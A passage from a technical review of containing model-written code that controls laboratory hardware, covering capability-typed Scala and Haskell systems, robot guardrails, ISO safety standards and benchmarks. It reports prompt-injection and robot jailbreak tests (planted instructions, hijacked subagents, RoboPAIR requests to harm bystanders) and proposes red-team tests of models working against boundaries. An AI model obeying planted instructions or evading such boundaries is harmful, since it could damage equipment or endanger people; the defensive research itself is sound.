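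STELP would also need changes before it could operate hardware. It enforces some limits only when the program reaches the line that would break them. In one of the paper's examples, a program calls two permitted tools and then tries to open a network connection, and only then does STELP stop it. With a telescope, the mount might already have turned by that point. STELP also repeats failed tool calls automatically, after increasing delays. That is sensible for a database search, but repeating a telescope movement after a timeout could make things worse. The added running time is trivial, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds per program.

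*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar subset in an agent that answers questions about medicines from databases such as the US regulator's drug labels. For each search, the agent writes a short program. A checker rejects unbounded loops and constructs that run text as code, and allows only listed imports and built-in functions. The program then runs under a strict time limit in a sandbox whose only outside connection is a proxy.

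If the program fails at any stage, DrugClaw uses the database's standard search function, so the user still gets a result. A telescope system could do the same by running the ordinary `focus` routine when a model's own focusing program fails. DrugClaw's published scores measure the accuracy and sources of its answers, not how well the subset would withstand an attack. Its programs also only read records, so a mistake in one does less damage than a mistake in a program that moves a motor.

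### Code that can use only what it was handed

Any line of a Python program can normally open, by name, any file that the program's user account can open. In the object-capability model, which Mark Miller set out in his 2006 doctoral thesis *Robust Composition*, code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to a capability, an object that represents the resource and carries the permission to use it. Code can't create that reference from a piece of text such as a file name, so other code has to pass it one.

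Under this rule, a function that never received the telescope object can't move the telescope, no matter how the function is written. The function can use only the objects the designers choose to give it, so they don't have to list forbidden operations.

The rule works only if the language gives code no other way to obtain a resource. The language must not provide a file-opening function that any code can call, and it must not let code use reflection to access an object's internals. Python does both. Some older languages, such as E and Joe-E, were built around capabilities and enforce them while the program runs. Three systems from 2026 go further and use types to check a program before it starts.

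A type describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a picture. Odersky and colleagues use Scala 3, a general-purpose language with an experimental feature called capture checking. With this feature, a function's type also lists the capabilities the function retains.

### A typed telescope

The telescope class could offer this operation in Scala:

```scala
def withTelescope[T](target: String)(block: Telescope^ => T): T
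```

It points at the target, lends the telescope to a block of code and parks the telescope when the block ends. The `^` tells the compiler to track the telescope as a capability. `T` stands for the type of whatever the block returns. A model could then write this program, which the compiler accepts:

```scala
withTelescope("M101"): telescope =>
  for n <- 1 to 50 do
    telescope.save(telescope.expose(300))
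```

The compiler rejects the next one:

```scala
val later = withTelescope("M101"): telescope =>
  () => telescope.expose(300)

later()
```

The block in this program returns a function that would take a picture, and the last line calls that function after the telescope has parked. The function's type is `() ->{telescope} Picture`, which means it takes no input, retains `telescope` and returns a picture. But `telescope` exists only inside the block, so the block's result can't have a type that mentions it. The compiler reports the error before the telescope moves. Python would run the equivalent program, and `expose` would have to detect the problem itself.

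Types can also mark a calculation as harmless. Suppose the designers want the model to write its own formula for choosing the sharpest picture:

```scala
def best(pictures: List[Picture], score: Picture -> Double): Picture
```

The thin arrow in `Picture -> Double` means that `score` takes a picture, returns a number and retains no capabilities. The model can write any formula, and the designers know without reading it that the formula can't move the telescope, save a file or send the picture to anybody.

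The compiler has no information about M101's position or the time of sunrise, so these types don't replace any of the class's checks on altitude and exposure time. A program can also pass the type check and then run forever, so it still needs a time limit.

### Scala: tracking what code retains

TACIT, the Scala system built by Odersky and colleagues, compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that excludes reflection and other features that could hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT protects secret data by wrapping it in a container. The agent can apply a calculation to the contents only if the calculation retains no capabilities, and the result stays in a container. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only asterisks.

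In the same test as the 11 malicious requests, the researchers also combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, which gave 120 trials for each model. Some of the instructions contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. With the containers, neither model leaked a secret in any trial. Without them, all 120 attacks still failed against Sonnet 4.6, but three succeeded against MiniMax M2.5. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the tasks with the containers and MiniMax 90.0%, both higher than without them.

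TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, where one of 1,926 trials was scored as a successful attack. In that trial, a user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had added praise for another hotel to its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo's scoring was based only on whether the other hotel's name appeared.

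Writing Scala did little harm to the models' performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software faults, one model scored slightly lower with typed programs, at 41.7% against 43.3%. The designers of a new system would have more work to do, because the reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines long and somebody who understands capture checking has to write code of this kind.

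The guarantee assumes that the compiler, the library and the system that runs the program are all correct. Researchers have used proof software to prove the basic capture-checking rules sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode needs a further argument. TACIT also doesn't prevent a program from revealing information through its timing, for example by taking longer when a secret has a certain value. Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well.

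### Haskell: effects in the type

Zhou and colleagues use Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside itself. In their system, ELBA, the developer states the type that the agent's program must have. If that type permits only telescope operations, a program that also writes a file or contacts a server fails the type check. A few standard Haskell functions can hide an effect, but an established subset of the language, Safe Haskell, excludes them.

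The designers can also create types that only their own code can produce. In one experiment, an agent compiled lists of scientific references, and ELBA let it write only references it had fetched from a bibliographic database. It produced 925 references with no errors in the authors, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search made errors in 19 of 1,002. Similarly, if a telescope class's `point_at` accepts only coordinates from the catalogue, the model can't point the telescope at a position it made up. A type for file paths could likewise restrict `save` to paths inside the approved folder.

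The main security test used AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all of its standard attacks even without ELBA's policies, so Zhou and colleagues made the test harder. In ELBA, an agent reads outside data by passing it to a subagent, which is another call to the model. The researchers changed the software so that a subagent given a planted instruction received nothing else and treated that instruction as its task. This simulates an attacker who always persuades the model.

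| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Each figure is out of 735 trials. AgentDojo's automatic scoring marked 29 of the trials with policies as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues examined those 29 and found no violation.

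This is strong evidence for one kind of boundary, since the boundary doesn't rely on the model resisting anything. But the policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Under these policies, an agent that reads data from an untrusted source keeps only the permissions of that source. A telescope agent that read a public star catalogue might then lose the right to point the telescope, even though it needed the catalogue to find its target. To avoid this, the designers would have to declare the catalogue trustworthy or extract only the coordinates from it.

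ELBA provides some of this protection while the program runs. It uses an existing Haskell library that tracks where data came from and raises an error when a program tries to use that data in a forbidden way. Zhou and colleagues also prove mathematically that adding agents doesn't weaken any property the language's type system enforces. The proof assumes the language itself is correct, so it doesn't rule out faults in the compiler or the libraries.

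### LACUNA: checking code at the point of use

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with TACIT, lets a program call the model at any point and state the type of result it needs. The model writes Scala code, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had typed it at that point, so the code can use only the variables and functions available there. A developer can therefore make the telescope available in one part of a program but not in the next.

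The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose a model's code points the telescope, takes a picture and then returns text where the program expected a picture. In Python, the error would appear after the telescope had moved. LACUNA rejects the code before it runs, so the model can try again while the telescope is still in its original position.

The researchers wrote about 400 small tests of the type checks, and LACUNA passed them all. On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues connect these successes with a known limit of their method, that an attacker can still persuade the model to misuse a capability the task needs. How strict the protection is depends on which capabilities the developer makes available.

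The LACUNA paper describes the system's performance as "on par" with ordinary tool calls, but its results are less favourable. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the figures were 29.1% and 33.2%. Gemini also had trouble writing valid Scala, and in one group of tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its code. Such rejections are safe, but a telescope would make few observations if nearly every program were rejected.

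LACUNA's capability checks and the safe mode it shares with TACIT are both optional. Without safe mode, code can use reflection or start an outside program, and Zhao and colleagues say developers must then treat the code like any other untrusted code.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

The published tests cover different boundaries and attackers, so they can't show which reply works best. A dash means the main experiments include no such test.

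| System | Honest mistakes | Planted instructions | Malicious user | Model working against the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELP | 470 programs with inserted faults | – | – | – |
| TACIT | – | 240 trials with secrets, 1,926 on AgentDojo | 22 requests | – |
| ELBA | 925 references | 2,940 trials with hijacked subagents | – | – |
| LACUNA | About 400 small tests | 1,898 trials on AgentDojo | – | – |

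The last column is empty even though Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT to withstand a model that cooperates fully with an attacker. Their experiments used ordinary models, and they chose the attacks in advance. The builders of each system also ran its tests. None of the experiments involved a physical device, and none measured process separation on its own, although process separation is probably the easiest defense for a laboratory to adopt.

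A better comparison would put the same telescope class, with a simulated mount, behind each kind of boundary. To test for honest mistakes, researchers could give several models a few thousand ordinary requests, then count the bypasses and the harmless programs that the boundary rejected. To test planted instructions, they could hide text in catalogues and error messages and assume that the model obeys it, as Zhou and colleagues did. Skilled people could play the malicious users, with a prize for getting past the boundary. For the hardest case, researchers could give a model the boundary's source code, tell it to move the mount without permission, and let it learn from thousands of rejected attempts.

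The results would need different statistics. Honest mistakes happen more or less at random, so it is meaningful to measure their rate. If a boundary has no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. For 120 trials, that limit is 2.5%, or one program in 40, which is too high for a telescope that runs dozens of programs a night. For 3,000 trials, it is 0.1%.

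The rate at which code gets around the class is much less informative when there is an attacker, who can repeat whatever worked. One success in 3,000 attempts may be enough to let the attacker use the telescope every night until somebody fixes the flaw. For malicious users and hostile models, the researchers would need to report how much time, money and inside knowledge the attackers had, and whether any of them succeeded.

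## Harm done with permitted calls

Even if a telescope class passed all of those tests, leaving model-written code no other route to the hardware, a program could still burn out the focuser's motor using only permitted calls, as in Yan Wang's example. Valid recipes also produced two faulty mirrors on the sputtering machine, whose validator does not model film growth.

A class that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over many calls, results from a combination of two settings, or happens in another system that the call triggers. The numbers in the next three examples are illustrative.

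### Many small steps

A focuser can travel 10,000 steps from one end to the other, and the class lets a program move it by at most 500 steps per call. If the focuser starts at the inner end, 20 calls move it to the outer end, and the 21st drives it against the stop. Lowering the limit to 100 steps doesn't prevent this, because a program can do the same thing with 101 calls.

The class has to check where each movement would end as well as how long it is:

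```python
def move_focuser(self, steps):
    if not -500 <= steps <= 500:
        raise Refused("Move by at most 500 steps per call.")
    target = self._focuser.position() + steps
    if not 0 <= target <= 10_000:
        raise Refused(f"That would take the focuser to {target}, "
                      "but its range is 0 to 10,000.")
    self._focuser.move_to(target)
```

This repair needs an accurate position. Many small motors have no position sensor, so their controllers estimate position by counting the steps they command, and the count is wrong if the motor slips or somebody turns the focuser by hand. The designers can make the focuser move to a limit switch at the start of each night and reset its count there, which takes time. They can also keep it at least 200 steps from either end, which gives up 4% of its travel.

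Heat builds up too, but it also dissipates, so a fixed total would be too strict. The class could instead let the motor run for 60 seconds in any ten minutes. A focusing routine that needs 80 seconds of movement would then have to wait nine minutes before its last 20 seconds. The record of motor time, like the nightly exposure budget, has to carry over from one program to the next.

### Two settings that are safe separately

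A laser beam passes through a crystal that tolerates 100 milliwatts. Two channels feed the beam, each limited to 60 milliwatts. A program that sets both channels to 60 milliwatts stays within their limits but sends 120 milliwatts through the crystal.

The simplest fix is to lower each channel's limit to 50 milliwatts. This works even if different programs control the two channels, but neither channel can then supply 60 milliwatts alone, even though that is safe. The class could instead limit the sum, which would permit 60 and 40 together. It would need both settings before changing either one, and the order of commands would matter. To go from 60 and 30 to 30 and 60, a program would have to lower the first channel before raising the second, because the opposite order briefly produces 120 milliwatts.

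Knowing which combinations need a limit is harder, because twenty devices form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to test. The designers can start from what the devices share, such as a beam, a power supply, a cooling circuit or a stretch of bench. This takes somebody who knows the equipment, and the trapped-ion team left the job to its operators.

### One call that starts a larger process

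GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, accepts requests from other software through an API. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* points out that one such request can start a workflow, an automated series of steps that may run shell commands, change files and use the network. A model without a shell could therefore trigger shell commands with a single permitted call.

The danger depends on who controls the workflow's commands. If people wrote the workflow and the model can't edit it, the model only chooses when to run it. But if the model may also edit a script that the workflow uses, it can run almost any command that the workflow's account can.

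Other programs can also multiply the effects of permitted calls. Suppose a telescope program makes 50 permitted calls, each saving a picture in a folder, and another program emails each new picture to the 40 members of an astronomy club. The 50 calls then result in 2,000 emails.

To fix this, the designers have to trace each operation to its final effect and narrow the chain where they can. For example, they could let the model start only one named workflow, protect that workflow's scripts from editing, and run it under an account with few permissions. The model would lose some useful automation, and the designers would never finish the tracing, because other people may control the later parts of the chain. Somebody could later add a shell command to the workflow, and the class would still pass all its old tests.

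### A robot arm with limits on its movements

Researchers at Ghent University recorded how often permitted movements went wrong on a real robot. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single workstation, to a small arm with a two-fingered gripper and a wrist camera. The model wrote its own programs, including code to find objects in the camera's pictures, but it could reach the arm only through a service with nine operations. Four gathered information, such as a picture or the arm's position. Four others moved the tool, the joints or the gripper, or lowered the tool until it touched something. The ninth locked and unlocked the motors.

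The service applied the same limits to direct tool calls and to the model's programs. If a target position was outside a box-shaped workspace, the service moved the target back inside. It also capped tool speed, joint speed and gripper force. The motors were locked when the service started, but the model could unlock them.

The tasks used children's toys. The model had to stack or sort cups, put blocks into a shape sorter with about a millimetre of clearance on each side, and rebuild a tower of rings. Its written instructions covered one version of each game, and the researchers tested it on versions with other colours, sizes or shapes. They ran nine tasks five times each.

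| Game | Trials | Successes without intervention | Small interventions | Emergency stops | Protective stops | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 25 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shape sorter | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rings | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 45 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

In a small intervention, the operator stood a fallen object upright or put it back on the table. The operator triggered the emergency stop, while the arm triggered the protective stops itself. Some trials had more than one of these events. One ring trial had none but still failed because the model mismeasured two rings and built the tower in the wrong order.

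All eight stops followed movements that the service had allowed. Its checks covered only the tool's centre point, which lies between the fingertips. In two trials, the model mistook a standing prism for one lying on its side and turned the tool 90 degrees in mid-air to grasp it. The centre point stayed inside the box, but the gripper's body swung towards the arm in one trial and into the table in the other. The operator stopped the first movement and the arm stopped the second. The position and the angle were each acceptable, but together they put the gripper in the wrong place.

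The other six protective stops happened when the arm pressed down on a cup, the shape sorter or the rod for the rings. In one of these trials, the model mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and pushed a cube into it harder and harder. The service's force cap limited how hard the gripper squeezed but not how hard the arm pushed.

A check on the whole gripper would need a model of its shape, the arm, the table and anything the gripper was holding. Talwar and colleagues suggest giving the agent a simulation that includes the robot's own body, or adding a camera that can see it. To prevent hard pushes, the service could require every descent near an object to use the operation that stops on contact. That would be slow, because the arm pauses after each small step to measure the force.

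The 45 trials took 15.8 hours and included 1,034 motion commands, so there was a stop about every two hours, or every 129 commands. The arm's own controller triggered seven of the eight stops, but its safety system doesn't protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool on the end of the arm), according to *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* by Universal Robots, the arm's manufacturer. An installer can set up safety planes that limit the position of the tool, or of the tool and the elbow. A plane along the tabletop might have prevented the collision with the table, but not those with the cups.

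This small study tested one model on one arm. The limits may have made the collisions milder, but the study has no comparison without them. When the model repeated 17 tasks it had already completed, with the objects in new places, it took about half as long, but one trial still ended in a protective stop. A stronger model would probably misread fewer scenes, but it could still swing the gripper into the table by mistake, because the service would check only one point.

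### Checking what a plan would do

Limits on position and speed apply to a movement in the same way whether the reason for it is good or bad. A wheeled robot that drives to a doorway at a safe speed could be delivering a parcel or blocking an exit during a fire.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that takes the robot's surroundings into account. Its designers write general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of the people, objects and places around the robot. It converts the rules into specific restrictions for the current scene, such as staying out of a particular area. The model never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't make it ignore the rules.

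The model writes these restrictions in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Ordinary software then checks each step of the robot's plan against them. If the plan breaks a restriction, the software replaces the plan with one that satisfies them all.

In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Unlike a fixed list of forbidden places, RoboGuard could add a restriction when the robot detected a person, and it stopped the robot from approaching.

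The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including knocking a shelf onto a bystander and secretly watching someone. They worded each request in ten ways and tried each version in three simulated environments, which gave 210 trials per attack. A planner based on GPT-4o controlled the robot.

| How the attacker made the request | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
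| Directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a template meant to mislead the model | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With RoboPAIR, an automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With RoboPAIR and access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and with none when RoboGuard was active. The robot completed all ten safe tasks either way, but ten tasks are too few to show that RoboGuard rarely blocks useful work.

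Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the restrictions, but the proof doesn't show that the restrictions are the right ones. The remaining failures happened when the model missed a restriction, for example by not recognizing that a hammer could be a weapon. In a separate test in the office building, the attack succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it didn't.

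RoboGuard might not have prevented the collisions in Ghent. It depends on an accurate map, and the Ghent model often misread the scene. If the map had contained the same error, RoboGuard would have checked the plan against a faulty map. Ravichandran and colleagues say their logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the robot's dynamics, such as how quickly it can stop, so RoboGuard can't replace numerical limits. Each check also requires an additional language model call, which uses about 4,300 tokens.

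### What industrial robot standards require

Factories protect people from robots with safety functions, which work like interlocks. One such function might slow the robot when somebody approaches. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of the main standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tools and surrounding equipment.

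Under Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025), the task program is also part of the application. If a model writes a new program every night, the robot's installers would presumably have to assess everything the interface permits. The standard applies to laboratories closed to the public, but only to robots with at least three programmable axes, such as the six-axis Ghent arm. A two-axis telescope mount is outside the standard, although its designers could follow the same principles.

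Safety functions also have to be reliable. A related standard, ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023), defines five performance levels, a to e, by how often a safety function may fail dangerously per hour. The old edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d. The new edition gives each function its own default level, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. The default is c for an emergency stop, and d for both a protective stop and the function that keeps a robot below 250 millimetres per second in reduced-speed mode. Designers can choose another level if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

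IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO's table of contents lists it as normative, which would make it part of the requirements. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 functions, up from only a few in 2011. In September 2026, the European Union recognized both parts under its machinery law, so manufacturers who follow them can presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

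These levels require far more reliability than a few days of trials could demonstrate. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from an automation equipment maker, lists fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours as one way to meet the minimum. That limit is equivalent to one failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. A laboratory would have to run the function for about 770 years without a failure to establish this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone. Engineers therefore have to rely on known component failure rates, built-in fault detection and a controlled design process.

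Ordinary application code may perform a safety function only if it is developed as safety software. Under ISO 13849-1, the safety-related part of a control system can combine hardware and software, and can be built into the machine's normal controls. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) covers both software and mechanical limits on a robot's motion.

The conditions are strict, however. In *Safety-related application software for machinery* (2024), DGUV, the umbrella organization for Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists separation from other functions, a suitable programming language, validated software modules and recognized programming guidelines. It also requires developers to follow the V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Bohlscheid (2025) said in a talk at a workplace-safety conference that basic measures are enough for levels a and b, while c, d and e need additional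 ones.

ISO 13849-1 also distinguishes between programming languages of limited variability, in which programmers mainly combine ready-made functions, and those of full variability, which can express almost anything. The choice between them resembles the choice between a small telescope language and Python.

A company therefore couldn't count the limits in an ordinary Python class as safety functions until it had developed and validated them in this way. A newly generated program would hardly ever qualify, because nobody could complete the process before each run. DGUV notes that programming safety functions usually takes more work on standard controls than on certified ones. It would normally make sense to put the limits that protect people in the robot's certified controller, and use the class to protect samples, equipment and the night's work. The class must not let the model change the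 controller's safety settings, because a permitted call could then switch off the limits that protect people from all the other calls.

### Records that would settle the dispute

The best evidence of how much a boundary protects would be incident records from systems that had run unattended for months. The Ghent trials can't provide this because they were short and the operator was there to pick up fallen cups. In a chemistry laboratory at night, a beaker could spill with nobody there to clean it up.

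Long records would also reveal problems that build up slowly. A telescope computer that saves 10 gigabytes a night to a 4-terabyte disk will run out of space after 400 nights, which an afternoon of testing would not show. To show with 95% confidence that an arm needs fewer than one protective stop per 1,000 hours, a laboratory would have to run it for about 3,000 hours without a stop, or 125 days around the clock.

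For each incident, the record should include the program, the state of the equipment, the damage, whether the code bypassed the interface or used only permitted calls, and what stopped the problem, if anything did. A collision that an interlock prevented still counts as this kind of failure. Laboratories would also have to report their total hours and number of commands so that others could calculate rates. If most of the damage came from permitted calls, designers would do better to add sensors and limits on totals and combinations than to strengthen the sandbox.

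## What a narrower interface costs in capability

Limits that prevent damage also make some useful tasks impossible and others harder. If `point_at` accepts only names from a star catalogue, no program can photograph a comet discovered last night. If it also accepts coordinates, a program can aim at the comet before each exposure but can't follow it during one. A comet that moves two arcseconds a minute would smear across ten arcseconds in a 300-second exposure, so the model would have to write a program that combines many short exposures, and it might do that badly.

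A wide interface can also make tasks harder. A model that can send raw motor commands could in principle photograph anything, but it would have to work out every step itself. Narrowing the interface may therefore make a few tasks impossible and the rest easier.

A model may fail to write a working program because the narrower interface lacks something the program needs, or because the model has trouble using the interface. Designers can distinguish these cases by giving an expert programmer the same task and interface. If the expert also fails, the interface probably lacks something, but if the expert succeeds, the difficulty lies with the model.

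### Eight levels of help

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, made this comparison with simulated robot arms. It tested 12 models on seven tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and passing an object from one arm to another. Each tier of the test gave the model different functions and information, and each task had 100 trials per tier.

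| Tier | Functions | Attempts | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | One | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | One | Positions estimated from camera images |
| S3 | Low-level | One | Camera data and examples of how to use each function |
| S4 | Low-level | One | Camera data and descriptions of the functions |
| M1 | High-level | Several | As in S2, plus printed output and error messages |
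| M2 | High-level | Several | As in M1, plus a new image after each attempt |
| M3 | High-level | Several | As in M1, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level | Several | As in S3, plus the feedback from M3 |

In the M tiers, the model could write another program after seeing the result of the last one. Nobody reset the scene between programs, so a dropped cube stayed where it fell.

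Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. The low-level programs crashed more often, but this explained only part of the difference. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote scripts with the same low-level functions, and these succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. The tasks were therefore possible in low-level code, and the models did poorly because that code is hard to write. No model matched the experts in a single attempt, though the experts could run and debug their scripts first.

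Even with S2's high-level functions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did much worse than the experts' scripts. It lifted a cube in 25% of trials, stacked cubes in 4% and wiped up the spill in 30%, while the scripts succeeded in 93%, 73% and 100%. After extra training by trial and error on these three tasks, the model reached 80%, 44% and 93%, so training can close some of the gap without changing the interface.

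### One primitive and the code that replaces it

With high-level functions, a program to lift a red cube can be very short:

```python
pick_up("red cube")
lift(height=0.20)
```

The next program does roughly the same with low-level functions. Two of them appear in *CaP-X*. `sam3_text_prompt` finds the pixels that match a description, and `solve_ik` calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at a given position. The rest of this example is illustrative.

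```python
image, depth = read_camera()
masks = sam3_text_prompt(image, "red cube")
if not masks:                                   # nothing found
    masks = sam3_text_prompt(image, "red block")

x, y, z = locate(masks[0], depth)               # centre of the cube, in metres
open_gripper()
move_joints(solve_ik(x, y, z + 0.10))           # stop above the cube
move_joints(solve_ik(x, y, z))                  # go down to it
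close_gripper()
move_joints(solve_ik(x, y, z + 0.20))
```

The model has many more chances to make a mistake here. Its code could fail to open the gripper or mix up the camera's coordinates with the robot's. If the code leaves out the stop above the cube, the arm may come in from the side and knock the cube over.

But the longer program can also try another description if the search for "red cube" finds nothing, which the short one can't do. Fu and colleagues found that models wrote such fallbacks when they had low-level functions, but couldn't with the fixed high-level functions.

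*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, includes an example that shows the same limitation. An agent's program aims at the centre of a moka pot's outline and misses the handle, so the agent changes the target to the handle. It couldn't have made that correction if the designers had written `pick_up` to always aim at the centre.

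### What feedback can replace

Several attempts with feedback made up for the missing high-level functions in at least one model, Gemini-3-Pro. With low-level functions and feedback (M4), it did better than with high-level functions and a single attempt (S2), and it could match its results with high-level functions and the same feedback (M3). Fu and colleagues show this only for Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest of their 12 models, so it may not hold for weaker ones.

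Feedback from printed output and error messages helped most models, but adding a raw image after each attempt made results worse than with text alone. A written description of what had changed in the scene helped more than either.

Repeated attempts are less attractive on real hardware than in a simulator. Pointing a telescope at the wrong object wastes a few minutes, but a robot arm that fails to grasp a beaker may spill it, which makes the second attempt harder.

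The researchers also built an agent called CaP-Agent0, which uses low-level functions and feedback, generates several candidate programs at each step and combines them. It had nine additional functions for routine calculations, which Gemini-3-Pro selected from successful programs by all 12 models. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the experts' single-attempt scripts on four of the seven tasks. In a separate test with a wheeled humanoid robot, it picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials and a soda can in 72%. The experts' programs succeeded in 36% and 72% of trials, and single-attempt low-level programs in 24% and 32%.

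Designers of a controlled class could borrow the idea of the nine functions by letting a model work with low-level functions in a simulator, looking for code that it keeps rewriting, and turning the useful parts into methods. They would have to test each method, because a function that worked once may fail elsewhere. Li and colleagues report that RoboBridge, a system that stores procedures for reuse, fell from 94% to 63% on one set of tasks when its developers removed the validation step.

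### Weak models and strong models

A narrow interface should help a weak model most, because the designers have already solved the parts the model would get wrong. A strong model can solve those parts itself, so it gains less and still loses the options the interface excludes.

The best direct evidence comes from Embodied Skill Bench (Li et al.), which provides 250 ready-made skills for acting, seeing and recalling experience. It tests agents on 100 simulated household tasks with altered objects, positions or instructions. Suitable skills raised a weaker model's success rate from 11% to 63%. In a separate run, the strongest model's success rate fell from 92% to 61% when it could act only through skills.

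These figures measure the effects of different changes. The weaker model improved when researchers added skills, while the stronger one got worse when they removed everything else. A telescope class that offers both `focus()` and a range-checked `move_focuser(steps)` might therefore suit both models, but it would have more methods to check.

OpenRUA, at the other extreme, gives a coding agent a terminal, the robot's standard software interface, documentation and a few starter scripts, but almost no ready-made functions for the task. With Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the *CaP-X* tasks. On two harder sets of household tasks, it reached 72.5% with Opus 5 but only 24.0% with Claude Sonnet 5, so the lack of help hurt the weaker model's performance far more. The 99.0% isn't directly comparable with the experts' 88.5%, because the agent could correct itself during each trial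 and the experts' scripts had only one attempt.

*CaP-X* tested Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, among other models. Newer models have superseded all three, so its low scores for single attempts are weak evidence about current models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have also been superseded. The finding that help makes less difference to stronger models should hold for longer than any of the percentages, although OpenRUA and *CaP-X* used different procedures.

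### Operations that no program can replace

Even a better model can't use a sensor that the interface leaves out. FORCA, another system in the survey, ran on a real arm with and without readings of the force on the arm, using Claude Fable 5 and the same skills and instructions in both conditions. With force data, its programs opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task. Without it, they opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once.

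This kind of gap is often easy to close. The designers could add one method that reports the force, or one that moves the arm until the force reaches a limit. Either method could also make the system safer. In the Ghent trials, the arm repeatedly pressed down too hard on cups and toys because the service limited only how hard the gripper squeezed.

Some gaps are much harder to close. In five of the seven tasks for ELEVATE, a four-legged robot with an arm had to reach further than its existing controller allowed. Coding agents limited to a fixed set of controllers failed these tasks. ELEVATE let Claude Opus 5.5 train new controllers in simulation, and the model then succeeded in at least 98.4% of trials on each task, though it may have used more computing power than the other agents. A laboratory that wants this flexibility has to let a model change how the robot balances and moves, which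 is far harder to check than a new method in a class.

### Newer models with less help

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what newer models could do with little assistance. A model controlled a simulated two-armed robot through functions for taking pictures, calculating positions and making limited movements. The interface did not provide object locations or suggest grasps, and the cameras did not measure depth. The model could call the functions directly or write Python programs that combined them.

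The researchers tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages its requests and tool calls. Each combination had three attempts at 25 tasks.

| Model and harness | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | 73.3% | 22 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the researchers' harness | 49.3% | 19 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 of 25 |
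| All nine combinations | 27.3% | – |

The weakest combination succeeded in 2.7% of attempts. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the two Opus results are already out of date.

Strong and weak systems also failed for different reasons. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the robot was never confirmed to have reached the right place. In another 77 it arrived but never clearly gained control of the object, and in 122 it reached the right area but didn't complete the step or lost the result. The six weaker combinations each had at least 34 attempts without a confirmed arrival, while GPT-6 Astra had eight. Functions that locate objects would probably help the weaker models most. Twelve of Astra's 20 failures came later, during grasping, placing or holding, so it might gain more from better control of contact. Lyu and colleagues kept the same interface throughout, so they couldn't test either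 possibility.

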